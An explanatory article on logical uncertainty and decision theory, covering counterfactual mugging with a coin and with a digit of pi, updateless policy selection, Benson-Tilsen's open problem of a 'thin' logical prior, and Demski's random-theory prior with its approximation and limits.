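# Thin logical priors: assigning probabilities to mathematical facts without learning them along the way

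## Uncertainty about mathematics and choosing a policy in advance

A logical prior assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent with limited computing time needs something like this because it must often act before it finishes its calculations. The subject lies between mathematical logic, probability theory and decision theory, and much of the discussion has taken place on the online forum LessWrong since 2009. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* asked for a "thin" logical prior: one that an agent can compute more and more precisely without taking in further mathematical facts, but that still contains enough information for choosing plans. The reasons for wanting one depend on how probability theory treats mathematics and on a puzzle about a bet that the agent hears of too late.

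### Priors, conditioning and logical omniscience

A prior is a set of weights on possible worlds, adding up to 1, that an agent holds before it looks at the evidence. When a fact comes in, the agent conditions on it: it strikes out every world in which the fact fails and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1 again. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight. There are four worlds, each with weight 1/4. On hearing that at least one coin fell heads, the agent removes the world with two tails, and the other three get 1/3 each. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the general rule is Bayes' law:

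P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The formula for conditional probability is undefined when P(e) = 0, so an agent cannot condition on something it has already ruled out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the two main elements of the Bayesian apparatus are the laws of probability, which constrain degrees of belief, and conditioning, which is the rule of inference.

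Probability theory suits coin flips better than theorems. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a reasoner that obeys the law must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces its probability down to 0. Either way, the reasoner can't assign the claim a probability of 10%. It must assign probability 1 to every theorem, however long the shortest proof, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

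Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the point with Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, which covers zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Peano arithmetic settles the result of every calculation that finishes, including any given digit of pi. But if it is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes certain general statements, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

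A model of these axioms is any structure in which they all hold, and there are many besides the ordinary whole numbers. A probability assignment is coherent if it gives logical truths probability 1, gives equivalent statements equal probability, and always makes P(A) the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). A coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over their models, by a theorem that Yuan believes is Haim Gaifman's. The probability of a statement is its chance of holding in a model drawn at random from that distribution. Such an assignment can give the consistency of Peano arithmetic a probability strictly between 0 and 1, since the statement holds in some models and fails in others. But the axioms settle every digit of pi, so the assignment must give the correct digit probability 1, because whatever the axioms prove holds in every model.

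Mathematicians do have doubts of this kind, and reasonably so. Yuan observes that most people, asked for the 10^100th digit of pi, would give each value a chance of about one in ten, although nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. A sensible estimate of the chance that a large number N is prime, before any trial division, is 1/ln N. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to trust the twin prime conjecture more after Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, and ask how much more trust the bound warrants. These are examples of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about logical facts (truths that proof or calculation alone can settle). It comes from limited computing time, not from missing observations.

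The traditional defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too severe for bets on mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only an omniscient reasoner is safe. Ian Hacking and others proposed enforcing the law about implication only once someone has proved the implication. But that doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof, when a decision maker has to use them. One developed proposal for assigning them is to use logical inductors, which are sequences of market prices for mathematical sentences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

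A logically uncertain agent also changes its probabilities in a way that conditioning on observations does not describe. It can run a calculation for another hour and, without observing anything new in the world, lower its probability for a claim about a digit from 1/2 to 0.

### The mugging with a physical coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents a puzzle about an agent that changes its mind at the wrong moment. Omega, a predictor that never errs or lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of this after the coin has landed tails.

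Seen from before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and being one that refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit at all. Nesov closes the obvious exits: Omega will never come back, and there is no appreciable share of parallel worlds in which the coin fell the other way.

An agent that chooses each act by its updated beliefs rules out heads once it sees tails, so it refuses to pay Omega. If it had heard of the deal a day earlier, it would have wanted to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. In fact, the agent would spend up to $4,950 on a device that makes its later self pay. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories share this fault. They are causal decision theory, which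 judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for.

Benson-Tilsen traces the conflict to a "caring measure", the weights an agent puts on possible worlds when it trades off outcomes between them. Before the toss, the agent gives heads and tails half the weight each, and afterwards it gives tails all of it. The agent values money as much as before, but its earlier and later selves make different trade-offs between the two worlds, much as two agents with different goals would. Benson-Tilsen doubts that beliefs and values separate cleanly enough to say that the agent only ever cared about the real world and has now found out which one that is. Observations always leave many worlds open, so the agent has to weigh gains in some against losses in others, and the weights affect its choices in the same way whether they are treated as part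 of probability or of utility.

A way of deciding is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it has no incentive to replace it with another. Updating is not reflectively stable in the mugging, because an agent that updates would rewrite itself before the toss if it could.

### Choosing the policy first

A policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might learn. In the mugging only two policies matter, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". An updating agent waits for its observation x and then picks the act a with the highest value of

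Σ P(w | x) × U(w, a), summed over the worlds w.

An updateless agent scores whole policies by its prior. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

and then does whatever π prescribes for x. Here U(w, π) is how things turn out in world w for an agent with that policy, including anything a predictor in w does because of the policy. In the heads world it is $10,000 for the paying policy and nothing for the refusing one. Observations still count, since π may prescribe different acts for different observations. They just have no influence on the weights P(w).

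The approach goes back to the computer engineer Wei Dai. His *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the decision as the task of a program that has its own source code and a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must output a string Y. The label "updateless" came later, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The method works as intended with the physical coin. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays on tails, and its earlier self has no reason to commit it to paying in advance.

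Whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting this predictor and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. Then the paying policy is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, which may not be to pay Omega, and a strange prior will lead it to make strange choices.

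The same structure appears without an infallible predictor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best choice, and Alice loses p² dollars. Once she holds a low card, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But Bob knows how she reasons. If she shows every low card, he takes a hidden card to be high, and she loses a dollar each time she holds a high one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every game. Before the draw, she would therefore like to commit to never showing her card. An updateless player keeps it hidden without a commitment.

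Demski and Garrabrant say this works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. An ideal Bayesian prior meets this condition because it contains all the possibilities from the start. An agent that is smaller than its world must think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions.

### The mugging with a digit of pi

The logical version replaces the coin with a far binary digit of pi that the agent cannot compute today but will be able to compute later. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $100. If it is 1, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0. Nesov introduced this version, with a decimal digit, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). As with the coin, the agent today gives each value probability 1/2, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once the agent has computed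 the digit and found a 0, paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) recasts the conflict as a programming task. An agent that cannot compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face Omega. The only thing that matters about the successor is whether it pays when asked. Deciding this is equivalent to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is 1 and loses $100 if it is 0. An agent that is willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write a successor that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is 0. From the successor's point of view, this is like having to hand over money because 2 + 2 = 4. According to the post, it is still hard to avoid the conclusion that a reflectively stable agent must keep a fixed logical prior and go on caring about worlds that it has shown to be contradictory.

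Repetition makes that harder to accept. In Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Omega returns every week with the same offer on the same coin or, in a second version, on the same binary digit of pi. An updateless agent's prior stays the same, so under the usual assumptions it pays every week forever. By the hundredth visit it has given away $10,000, and Demski expects many readers to feel that they are wasting money on a world that never existed.

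Using a mathematical digit instead of a physical coin also complicates Omega's task. Suppose the digit is in fact 1. Omega must work out what the agent would do if it were 0, which is mathematically impossible. An agent might try to exploit this with the rule "pay only if the digit is 1". A plain simulation of that agent would compute the digit, get 1 and pay, so Omega would reward an agent that never pays when the digit is 0. Nesov therefore has Omega find the step in the agent's program that computes the digit, replace it with a 0 and run the rest.

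A reader objected that no objective fact determines the outcome of such surgery, so the answer depends on how Omega is programmed. The same reader pointed to a cleaner version, in which Omega asks what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was 0. That question has a definite answer, which Omega can find by running the agent on that input. But a commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that an agent that checks the digit for itself will discover the lie.

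Even with Omega's side of the problem settled, the updateless remedy is harder to apply to the digit of pi than to the physical coin, because the agent must choose its policy using beliefs that do not yet include the outcome. The agent learns how the coin landed through its senses, so it can write down a prior, spend a year working out which policy scores best, and still give heads probability 1/2 at the end. It learns the digit by thinking, which is also how it works out what its policies would lead to. If it spends the year comparing policies by its best current judgement of mathematics, that judgement will at some point include the digit. From then on, if the digit is 0, the paying policy scores −$100 and the agent refuses to pay.

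Forbidding the agent to calculate the digit would keep the digit from affecting its choice of policy, but the agent would then pass up a certain win if someone offered it a straight bet on the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a September 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes the desired agent as one that pays in the mugging but calculates the same digit when offered the straight bet. So the agent must be able to find out the digit and act on it where its policy requires, while the weights it used to choose the policy stay as they were when the digit was unknown.

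## What a thin logical prior has to do

Benson-Tilsen posted the problem on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical research, in early 2017. MIRI (2017), the institute that had hosted the 2013 workshop, listed it in its February newsletter. According to Benson-Tilsen, people had been discussing the underlying ideas for some time. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, explained them to him more crisply and named the problem. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* reduces the problem to whether there is a prior over logical facts that takes very little computation and also performs well, in some sense, after an agent updates it on the results of computations. Most of the difficulty is in defining "performs well".

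A few months earlier, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, 2016) had introduced logical inductors. Benson-Tilsen thinks that logical induction solves much of logical uncertainty but leaves unclear how an agent should update on a computation. A logical inductor's market prices come from betting strategies called traders, which do calculations of their own. The results affect the prices even if nobody asked for them.

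### How learning changes what the agent cares about

The argument for thin priors starts from limited computing time. An agent that can't finish a calculation has to spread its weight over several answers, all but one of which contradict mathematics. In the mugging with the digit of pi, the agent puts half its weight on a world where the digit has the wrong value. It can't tell which of the two worlds is impossible, so it trades dollars in one against dollars in the other. Its caring measure therefore includes logically impossible worlds.

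When the agent calculates the digit, the weight on the wrong value drops to zero, and its trade-offs change as they do after a coin toss. The change can also come by degrees. Let q be the agent's weight on the digit being 1, the case in which Omega pays $10,000. Paying is the better policy as long as

10,000 × q > 100 × (1 − q)

which holds while q is above about 0.0099. A partial calculation that lowers q from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the earlier and later agents in agreement about this bet. One that lowers it to 0.001 sets them against each other, and the earlier agent now has a reason to bind the later one.

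One could reply that the agent cared only about the real world all along. This looks stronger here than it does for a physical coin, because an impossible world could never have been real. But the agent still had to choose before it knew which world was real, and it needed some set of weights to do so. A commenter on the post describes an apparent paradox in which the caring measure is naively thought of as fixed, yet can't be, because an agent has to learn logical facts. The commenter also wonders whether maximising expected utility is the wrong account of what an agent should do.

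For physical coins, the remedy is to choose the policy using a fixed prior. Benson-Tilsen asks for the logical counterpart, a computable prior over logical facts or counterfactuals that gives reasonable beliefs about what different decisions would lead to but "only knows a fixed set of logical facts". More broadly, he asks for any computable object that can serve as a general model of the world without creating conflicts that nobody can analyse between differently informed versions of one agent. A prior thin enough to compute and rich enough for choosing policies might make it possible to write down a reflectively stable agent. Benson-Tilsen sees such stability as the most basic way to contain instrumental goals (those an agent adopts as means to other goals), and as arguably necessary, in some form, for a safe agent.

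### The four requirements

The post asks for a prior that is updateless, knows the consequences of policies, can learn from computations, and is thin instead of small.

An agent that thinks longer can change its probabilities by conditioning on a result, or it can compute the prior itself to more decimal places. Updatelessness requires that computing the prior more precisely bring in no further logical facts. Benson-Tilsen says a prior incorporates a logical fact if computing the prior more precisely makes it start to penalise worlds for not satisfying that fact.

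Suppose the digit is 0 and the agent is computing the prior probability that it is 1. Successive estimates of 0.46, 0.497 and 0.5001 are harmless, because they approach a value that doesn't depend on the digit. The requirement forbids estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0003, because they show that the calculation determined the digit along the way and lowered the probability of the worlds in which it is 1. An agent that scored its policies by this second set of estimates would switch from paying Omega to refusing, although it had never conditioned on the digit.

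This rules out many mathematically well-defined priors. For example, a coherent assignment that is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic is also certain of every digit of pi. The assignment itself never changes, but an agent can only approximate it, and closer approximations contain more digits. Benson-Tilsen allows for a weaker requirement, that the prior be "updateless enough", which might be judged by whether the resulting agent is reflectively stable.

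Facts that the prior contains from the start cause no instability. For example, the third binary digit of pi after the point is 1. Suppose Omega demands $100 because the digit is 1, and would have paid $10,000 had it been 0. If the prior contains this digit, it gives no weight to the world where the digit is 0, so the policy of paying Omega is worth −$100 from the beginning. The agent refuses, and no earlier version of it would have wanted to commit it to paying. Benson-Tilsen accepts this refusal because the instability comes only from learning new facts.

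Updatelessness by itself is easy to achieve. A prior can use an independent fair coin toss to decide the truth of each sentence that isn't built out of others with "and", "or", "not" or "if". This coin-flip prior takes almost no work to compute, and thinking for longer never lowers a world's probability. But it is useless for choosing a policy, because it gives "Omega's program pays out" a probability of 1/2 whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, so the two policies come out equally good. The requirement about consequences excludes this prior. The agent uses the prior to compare the consequences of different policies, so the prior must somehow relate a policy to the output of a program that examines it.

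The coin-flip prior also fails the requirement about learning. An agent in a complicated world has to use extra thinking time, and Benson-Tilsen wants a prior that can use the logical information gained from any amount of computing. The coin-flip prior treats all sentences as independent, so after a million results it still gives the next unsettled sentence probability 1/2. A prior can also fail by giving probability zero to a result that the agent later obtains, because the agent then can't condition on it.

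An agent could avoid conflict with its later self by deciding everything at the start. Benson-Tilsen recalls that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested something like a "small" prior, a finite belief state that the agent computes once and uses to choose which computations to run. Those computations then determine what comes next. Benson-Tilsen grants that this agent is probably reflectively stable, though in a somewhat trivial sense, but an analyst can say almost nothing about its later behaviour except that it does whatever looked best when it made the choice. A thin prior would still serve as the agent's beliefs years later, so an analyst could use it to explain and predict what the agent does.

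The line between thin and small is only partly mathematical. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior that contains enough to learn from future computations, provided people understand it well enough to align the agent. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) sets a similar requirement. A single centre of control has to be simple enough for the agent to follow in its early steps, and the agent has to keep following it after becoming much more powerful.

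### The mathematical form of the prior

Benson-Tilsen's natural candidate is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The set of these sequences is written 2^ω, and the set of distributions over it is written Δ(2^ω). The sentences of a mathematical language are numbered, and the nth bit is 1 if the nth sentence is true, so each sequence describes a complete world, possible or not.

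One may want to restrict the distribution to worlds that are propositionally consistent, meaning free of contradictions detectable from "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. If the first three sentences are A, B and "A and B", this excludes every sequence beginning 1, 1, 0. A sequence can still assign 1 to a false claim about a digit of pi, because showing that the claim is false takes arithmetic.

One may also want the distribution to be efficiently computable. Let o be a finite dictionary of computations, with an outcome for each. An agent should be able to calculate P(o), the probability that all these outcomes hold, in time that is some reasonable function of the length of o.

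These two restrictions can conflict if dictionaries can contain arbitrary compound sentences. The prior must give every contradictory dictionary zero probability, and to allow conditioning it would have to give every consistent one a positive probability. A fast method for calculating P(o) would then also quickly decide whether any given formula of propositional logic can be true, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Dictionaries that list only the outputs of programs don't raise this difficulty in the same form.

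*Universal Inductors* describes an object of this general kind, a computable sequence of distributions on infinite bit strings in which axioms enter only when someone conditions on them. In the limit, every finite prefix of a string has positive probability, so the agent doesn't rule out a result in advance. But the distributions incorporate logical facts as the sequence advances, so a prior can have the right mathematical form without being thin.

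A more general option is a map from dictionaries to distributions, written Obs → Δ(2^ω). For each dictionary o it supplies a distribution P[o], and P[o](φ) is the agent's best guess at whether φ holds in the counterfactual world where computations turn out as o specifies. The map reduces to a single fixed distribution if, for every o, φ and ψ,

P[o ∪ {ψ}](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ)

Under this ratio condition, adding a result ψ to the dictionary always has the same effect as conditioning on it. To see why one distribution is then enough, write P for P[∅], the beliefs that go with an empty dictionary, and add two results in turn:

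P[{ψ₁, ψ₂}](φ) = P[{ψ₁}](φ and ψ₂) / P[{ψ₁}](ψ₂) = P(φ and ψ₁ and ψ₂) / P(ψ₁ and ψ₂)

The factor P(ψ₁) cancels. The same step works for any finite number of results, so P determines everything else.

As an example, let f be a program that calculates a digit, and let g be a program that calls f and puts its output through some further steps that the agent has not worked out. Sentence A is "f prints 1" and sentence B is "g prints 1". With an empty dictionary, the agent has these probabilities:

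| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A false | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each sentence has probability 0.5. The ratio condition requires P[{B}](A) to be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This is the right answer if the agent runs g and sees a 1, because the output of g is evidence about f.

Suppose instead that the agent reads B as an intervention, in which someone overwrites the output of g with a 1. Nothing that happens after f has finished can affect what f printed, so the agent leaves the probability of A at 0.5. Then P[{B}](A) = 0.5, the ratio condition fails, and no single distribution reproduces the agent's beliefs by conditioning. The two readings agree about how A affects B. If someone overwrites the output of f with a 1, g uses that 1, and the probability of B rises to 0.8, as it would after an ordinary observation.

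Causal counterfactuals are one-way in this sense, and so is the surgery in which Omega writes a 0 into the agent's program and runs the rest. Benson-Tilsen therefore calls the map strictly more general than a fixed distribution. He suggests that one could also distinguish known background facts, facts supposed for the sake of argument, and facts left open.

His remaining option is to replace each distribution with a map from actions to distributions, Act → Δ(2^ω), which gives the agent separate beliefs about what would follow each possible action. This works even for an action the agent is certain it won't take. With an ordinary prior, the agent would have to condition on taking that action, which is impossible when it has probability zero.

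Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches one way to obtain such beliefs. Each trader is given a possible action and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. The scheme can reward traders whose predictions were right for the actions that earlier agents in a sequence actually took. The current agent then has a separate belief state for each of its options, which it uses to compare their expected utilities. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. For example, an agent may keep believing that an action would be disastrous only because it avoids that action. The scheme addresses the consequences of actions but not updatelessness, since its traders still do their own calculations.

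### Maximum entropy and logical information

Classical probability has a standard way to avoid assuming too much. Among the distributions that fit what the agent has been told, it picks the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ P(w) × log P(w), summed over the worlds w,

which measures how evenly the weight is spread. For two unseen coins, this means equal weights on all the worlds that the agent has not ruled out. Benson-Tilsen would like the logical equivalent: a belief state that includes all the given results of computations and adds no logical information of its own. He puts the puzzle as "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?"

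The analogy is hard to extend to mathematics because maximising entropy requires the agent to know which worlds fit its information. With two coins, this is easy. In mathematics, if a world must agree with everything the axioms imply, then every remaining world has the correct digits of pi, and spreading probability evenly among them makes the agent logically omniscient. If a world only has to be propositionally consistent, and the agent has been given no mathematical results, the even spread is the coin-flip prior, which contains no information about the consequences of policies.

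An intermediate standard would keep all the worlds that the agent can't refute with a certain amount of work. But with more work the agent would refute more worlds, and a prior that changed to exclude them would be incorporating logical facts. The amount of work would therefore have to stay fixed, and the principle of maximum entropy gives no guidance on what amount to choose.

### Whether the requirements conflict

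The agent must not learn logical facts by thinking, but it must be able to learn them from computations. These requirements are compatible because they apply to different operations. Computing the prior more precisely should teach the agent nothing about a logical fact, such as the value of a digit, but conditioning on a computation's result should teach it as much as possible.

The straight bet from the 2013 workshop notes illustrates this. Suppose the agent wins $100 if it names the digit correctly and nothing otherwise. The policy "say 1" is worth $50. The policy "run f and say whatever it prints" is worth $100 if the prior gives probability 1/2 to f printing 1 and the digit being 1, and probability 1/2 to f printing 0 and the digit being 0. Such a prior includes the fact that f calculates the digit, but not which digit it is. The agent runs f and wins the bet, and it still pays Omega,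 because it chose both parts of its policy while each digit had probability 1/2. The coin-flip prior gives each of the four combinations of output and digit probability 1/4, so under that prior running f is worth $50, the same as guessing.

Updatelessness is harder to reconcile with knowing the consequences of policies, which often depend on a long computation. For example, the value of the policy "run program h and do what it prints" depends on the output of h, so the agent has to learn something about h to estimate that value better. Running h and conditioning on the result won't help it choose the policy, because it must score policies with the unconditioned weights. If the estimate improves because the agent computes the prior more precisely, the prior may be incorporating facts about h. It is safest for the prior to contain from the start whatever the agent needs to rank its policies.

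This doesn't make the requirements contradictory, because a fixed stock of facts can include general rules with infinitely many instances. The link between f and the digit could be one instance of a rule about programs and what they calculate. But the stock has to be good enough for situations that nobody foresaw when choosing it. Demski and Garrabrant raised the same difficulty for any updateless agent that is smaller than its world.

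Settling for "updateless enough" would make the requirement somewhat easier to meet, though how much easier depends on the stakes. If a bet wins W dollars when the digit is 1 and loses L dollars when it is 0, paying is the better policy as long as the probability assigned to 1 is above L / (W + L). In the mugging, the agent should still pay even if its prior drifts from 0.5 down to 0.02 as it refines it. With a prize of $110 instead of $10,000, the threshold is about 0.476, so a drift to 0.47 is enough to make the later agent reject the policy. A weakened requirement would therefore have to specify which bets the agent is likely to meet, or how large a loss from such reversals is acceptable.

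### Whether the problem is well posed

Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether decision theorists should be looking for a thin prior, because counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as probabilities and utilities are. If so, mathematics could not settle whether a given thin prior is good, since the answer would depend partly on human judgement.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a case that supports this worry. Two logical inductors face the mugging with a digit of pi, and Omega performs its surgery on both. In one, most of the influential traders compute the digit so obscurely that the surgery misses them. That inductor still believes the digit is 1 in the world where Omega has supposedly set it to 0, so it pays. In the other, the surgery changes what the traders do. Omega's verdict therefore depends on how the traders compute the digit, and Omega rewards or penalises what the post calls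 a ritual of cognition instead of what the agent does.

A prior that satisfies the ratio condition avoids this ambiguity, since "what if the digit were 0" then means conditioning on a 0. Some subjectivity remains, because someone still has to choose the distribution. In a comment on the post, Christiano accepted that what counts as a good thin prior may depend on human judgement, but he expected a solution to exist if one asks only for a prior that is not actively bad.

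## Priors that sample axioms at random, and how true proofs can mislead them

The coin-flip prior can't help an agent choose a policy because it settles each sentence with a separate toss. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) proposed a prior that also uses random draws, but in which each draw restricts the later ones.

### Drawing a theory one sentence at a time

A random grammar generates sentences of first-order logic, the standard formal language with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It picks each symbol with a fixed probability, so long sentences come up less often than short ones. The procedure keeps a sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, discards it otherwise, and repeats this forever. The prior probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the resulting theory.

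For example, suppose the procedure has already kept "A and B are not both true". Let A be a short sentence and B a longer one, so that A and "not A" each come up four times as often as either B or "not B", and ignore all other sentences. The first draw is A with probability 0.4, which rules out B. It is "not A" with probability 0.4, which leaves B at even odds. It is B with probability 0.1, which rules out A, and "not B" with probability 0.1, which leaves A at even odds. A therefore has probability 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and B has probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. A's probability is closer to 1/2 because the procedure usually settles A before B can constrain it.

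This procedure assigns probabilities coherently. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the procedure eventually draws and keeps it, and its probability is 1. If A is in the theory and A implies B, the procedure rejects any sentence that contradicts B, so it eventually adds B. The finished theory is complete, meaning that for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation.

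Every coherent assignment amounts to a set of weights on such theories. This is Gaifman's theorem, which *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dates to 1964. Demski contributed a particular set of weights that an algorithm can approach.

Hutter and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, want a prior to confirm general statements, so that seeing enough instances of "every number has property F" makes the agent confident of it. Demski concedes that the random-theory prior doesn't push such statements towards probability 1. First-order logic can't express that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, so a consistent theory can contain every instance along with the statement that an exception exists.

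Removing these theories makes the prior uncomputable. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and of every general statement whose instances it is certain of, is also certain of every truth of arithmetic, including those the axioms can't prove. No algorithm's estimates even converge to such an assignment of probabilities. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) accordingly lists Gaifman's and Hutter's work among the approaches that do not require computability even in the limit.

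### What an agent learns by approximating the prior

To run Demski's procedure, an agent must know whether a new sentence contradicts the old ones. No algorithm can always decide this. A contradiction may take any number of steps to derive, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. The agent would need an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can settle.

Demski therefore gives a way to approximate the prior. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the agent draws sentences until A or its negation turns up. After each draw it spends time t looking for a contradiction, and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. At the end of the round it records which of the two turned up, raises t by 1 and starts again with an empty theory. Every contradiction takes a finite time to find, so rounds with an undetected contradiction become a shrinking share of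 all rounds, and the share that end with A approaches A's prior probability.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, let A be the statement that the digit is 1, when it is really 0, and let every round start from the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose the agent first finds the proof that A is false when t reaches 1,000. About half of the first 1,000 rounds end with A and none of the later ones do, so after T rounds the estimated probability of A is roughly 500/T. After about 50,500 rounds it falls below 0.0099, the point at which paying Omega stops being the better policy. The agent began to penalise the worlds in which the digit is 1 just by computing its prior more precisely, without ever conditioning on the digit. Benson-Tilsen wants a thin prior to avoid this.

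Leaving out the axioms doesn't help, because a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication is enough to prove what any halting program prints. So "if these axioms hold, the digit is 0" is a theorem of pure logic, and the agent will come across its proof too.

Demski saw an advantage in how the approximations treat a statement as open until the agent finds a proof, and meanwhile judge it by how well it fits the evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues object that convergence guarantees very little about the probabilities assigned before then. An approximation could assign arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a program until the program has been run, and still converge to the right value.

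Their remedy is to draw random programs that print lists of sentences, instead of drawing the sentences one at a time. If some fast program can list a series of theorems, the estimates for those theorems approach 1 along the series, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time. This improves predictions but makes the prior less thin, because an agent that refines it takes in logical facts before proving them, again without conditioning on anything.

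### No computable prior is certain of every theorem

A better algorithm could not replace the approximations with an exact calculation. Suppose there were a computable and coherent distribution P that gave probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. An agent could use it to write down a complete theory. It would go through all sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation, making sure that everything it had kept so far had a positive joint probability. Let K be the conjunction of what it has kept, and φ the next sentence. By coherence,

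P(K) = P(K and φ) + P(K and not φ)

If P(K) is positive, at least one term on the right is positive, and the agent can calculate both with increasing precision until it finds a positive one. The finished theory would decide every sentence. It would contain all the theorems, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0, and it would be consistent, because a contradiction also has probability 0.

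But no algorithm can produce such a theory. If one could, some algorithm D would answer yes or no to every sentence, with yes for every theorem and no for every sentence the axioms refute. We could then write a program g that runs D on the sentence "g prints 0" and prints 1 if D answers yes, or 0 if D answers no. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) If D answers yes, g prints 1, so the axioms refute the sentence and D should have answered no. If D answers no, g prints 0, so the axioms prove the sentence and D should have answered yes. Since D is wrong in both cases, neither D nor P can exist. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences "recursively inseparable" because no algorithm that always halts can separate the two groups.

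### The December 2013 workshop

One way around this result is to ask for coherence only among finitely many sentences. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports on a MIRI workshop that took this approach. The participants considered a mathematician who keeps a finite set S of sentences in mind. The mathematician needs to give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if the proof that they are equivalent can be written out using only sentences in S.

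The participants settled, very roughly, on four properties for a good prior. It should be computable from S, with a quick way to approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom. As S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences are added. Any sentence of length ℓ that coherence doesn't rule out should have a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, so that the mathematician never treats a possible truth as negligible. Finally, after learning that 90% of a series of statements are true, the mathematician should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires otherwise.

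None of the four requires updatelessness. A larger S allows longer proofs, so a mathematician who enlarges S learns new logical facts without conditioning on them.

According to Hahn, a version of Demski's prior for finite S has the second and third properties. It is computable, though probably not quickly. It seems to fail on the fourth, as Paul Christiano first noticed. Suppose φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... are logically unrelated statements, each with probability 1/2, and we condition on exactly 90% of the statements from φ(1) to φ(10^100) being true. The procedure still settles them by fair coin tosses until 10^99 are false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 tosses. It must then make all the rest true.

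If the sampling process reached the statements in a random order, each would have probability 0.9. But it tends to reach short sentences first, while the tosses are still fair, so statements about numbers with short descriptions stay near 0.5. These include enormous numbers with a short formula, such as Hahn's example of the remainder on dividing 7^7^7^7 × π, rounded down, by 10^100. The average over the whole series must still be 0.9, so statements about numbers that can only be written out digit by digit have probabilities above 0.9. The agent becomes confident, without evidence, that exceptions are concentrated among the easily described numbers.

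The anomaly remains even if we condition on the 90% claim properly instead of imposing it at the start. Proper conditioning keeps every run of the procedure in which the claim turns out true, including those where it comes true by luck. But 10^100 fair tosses almost never come out 90% true. The chance of drawing the claim itself early on is small but vastly larger, so nearly all the remaining weight is on runs that did so.

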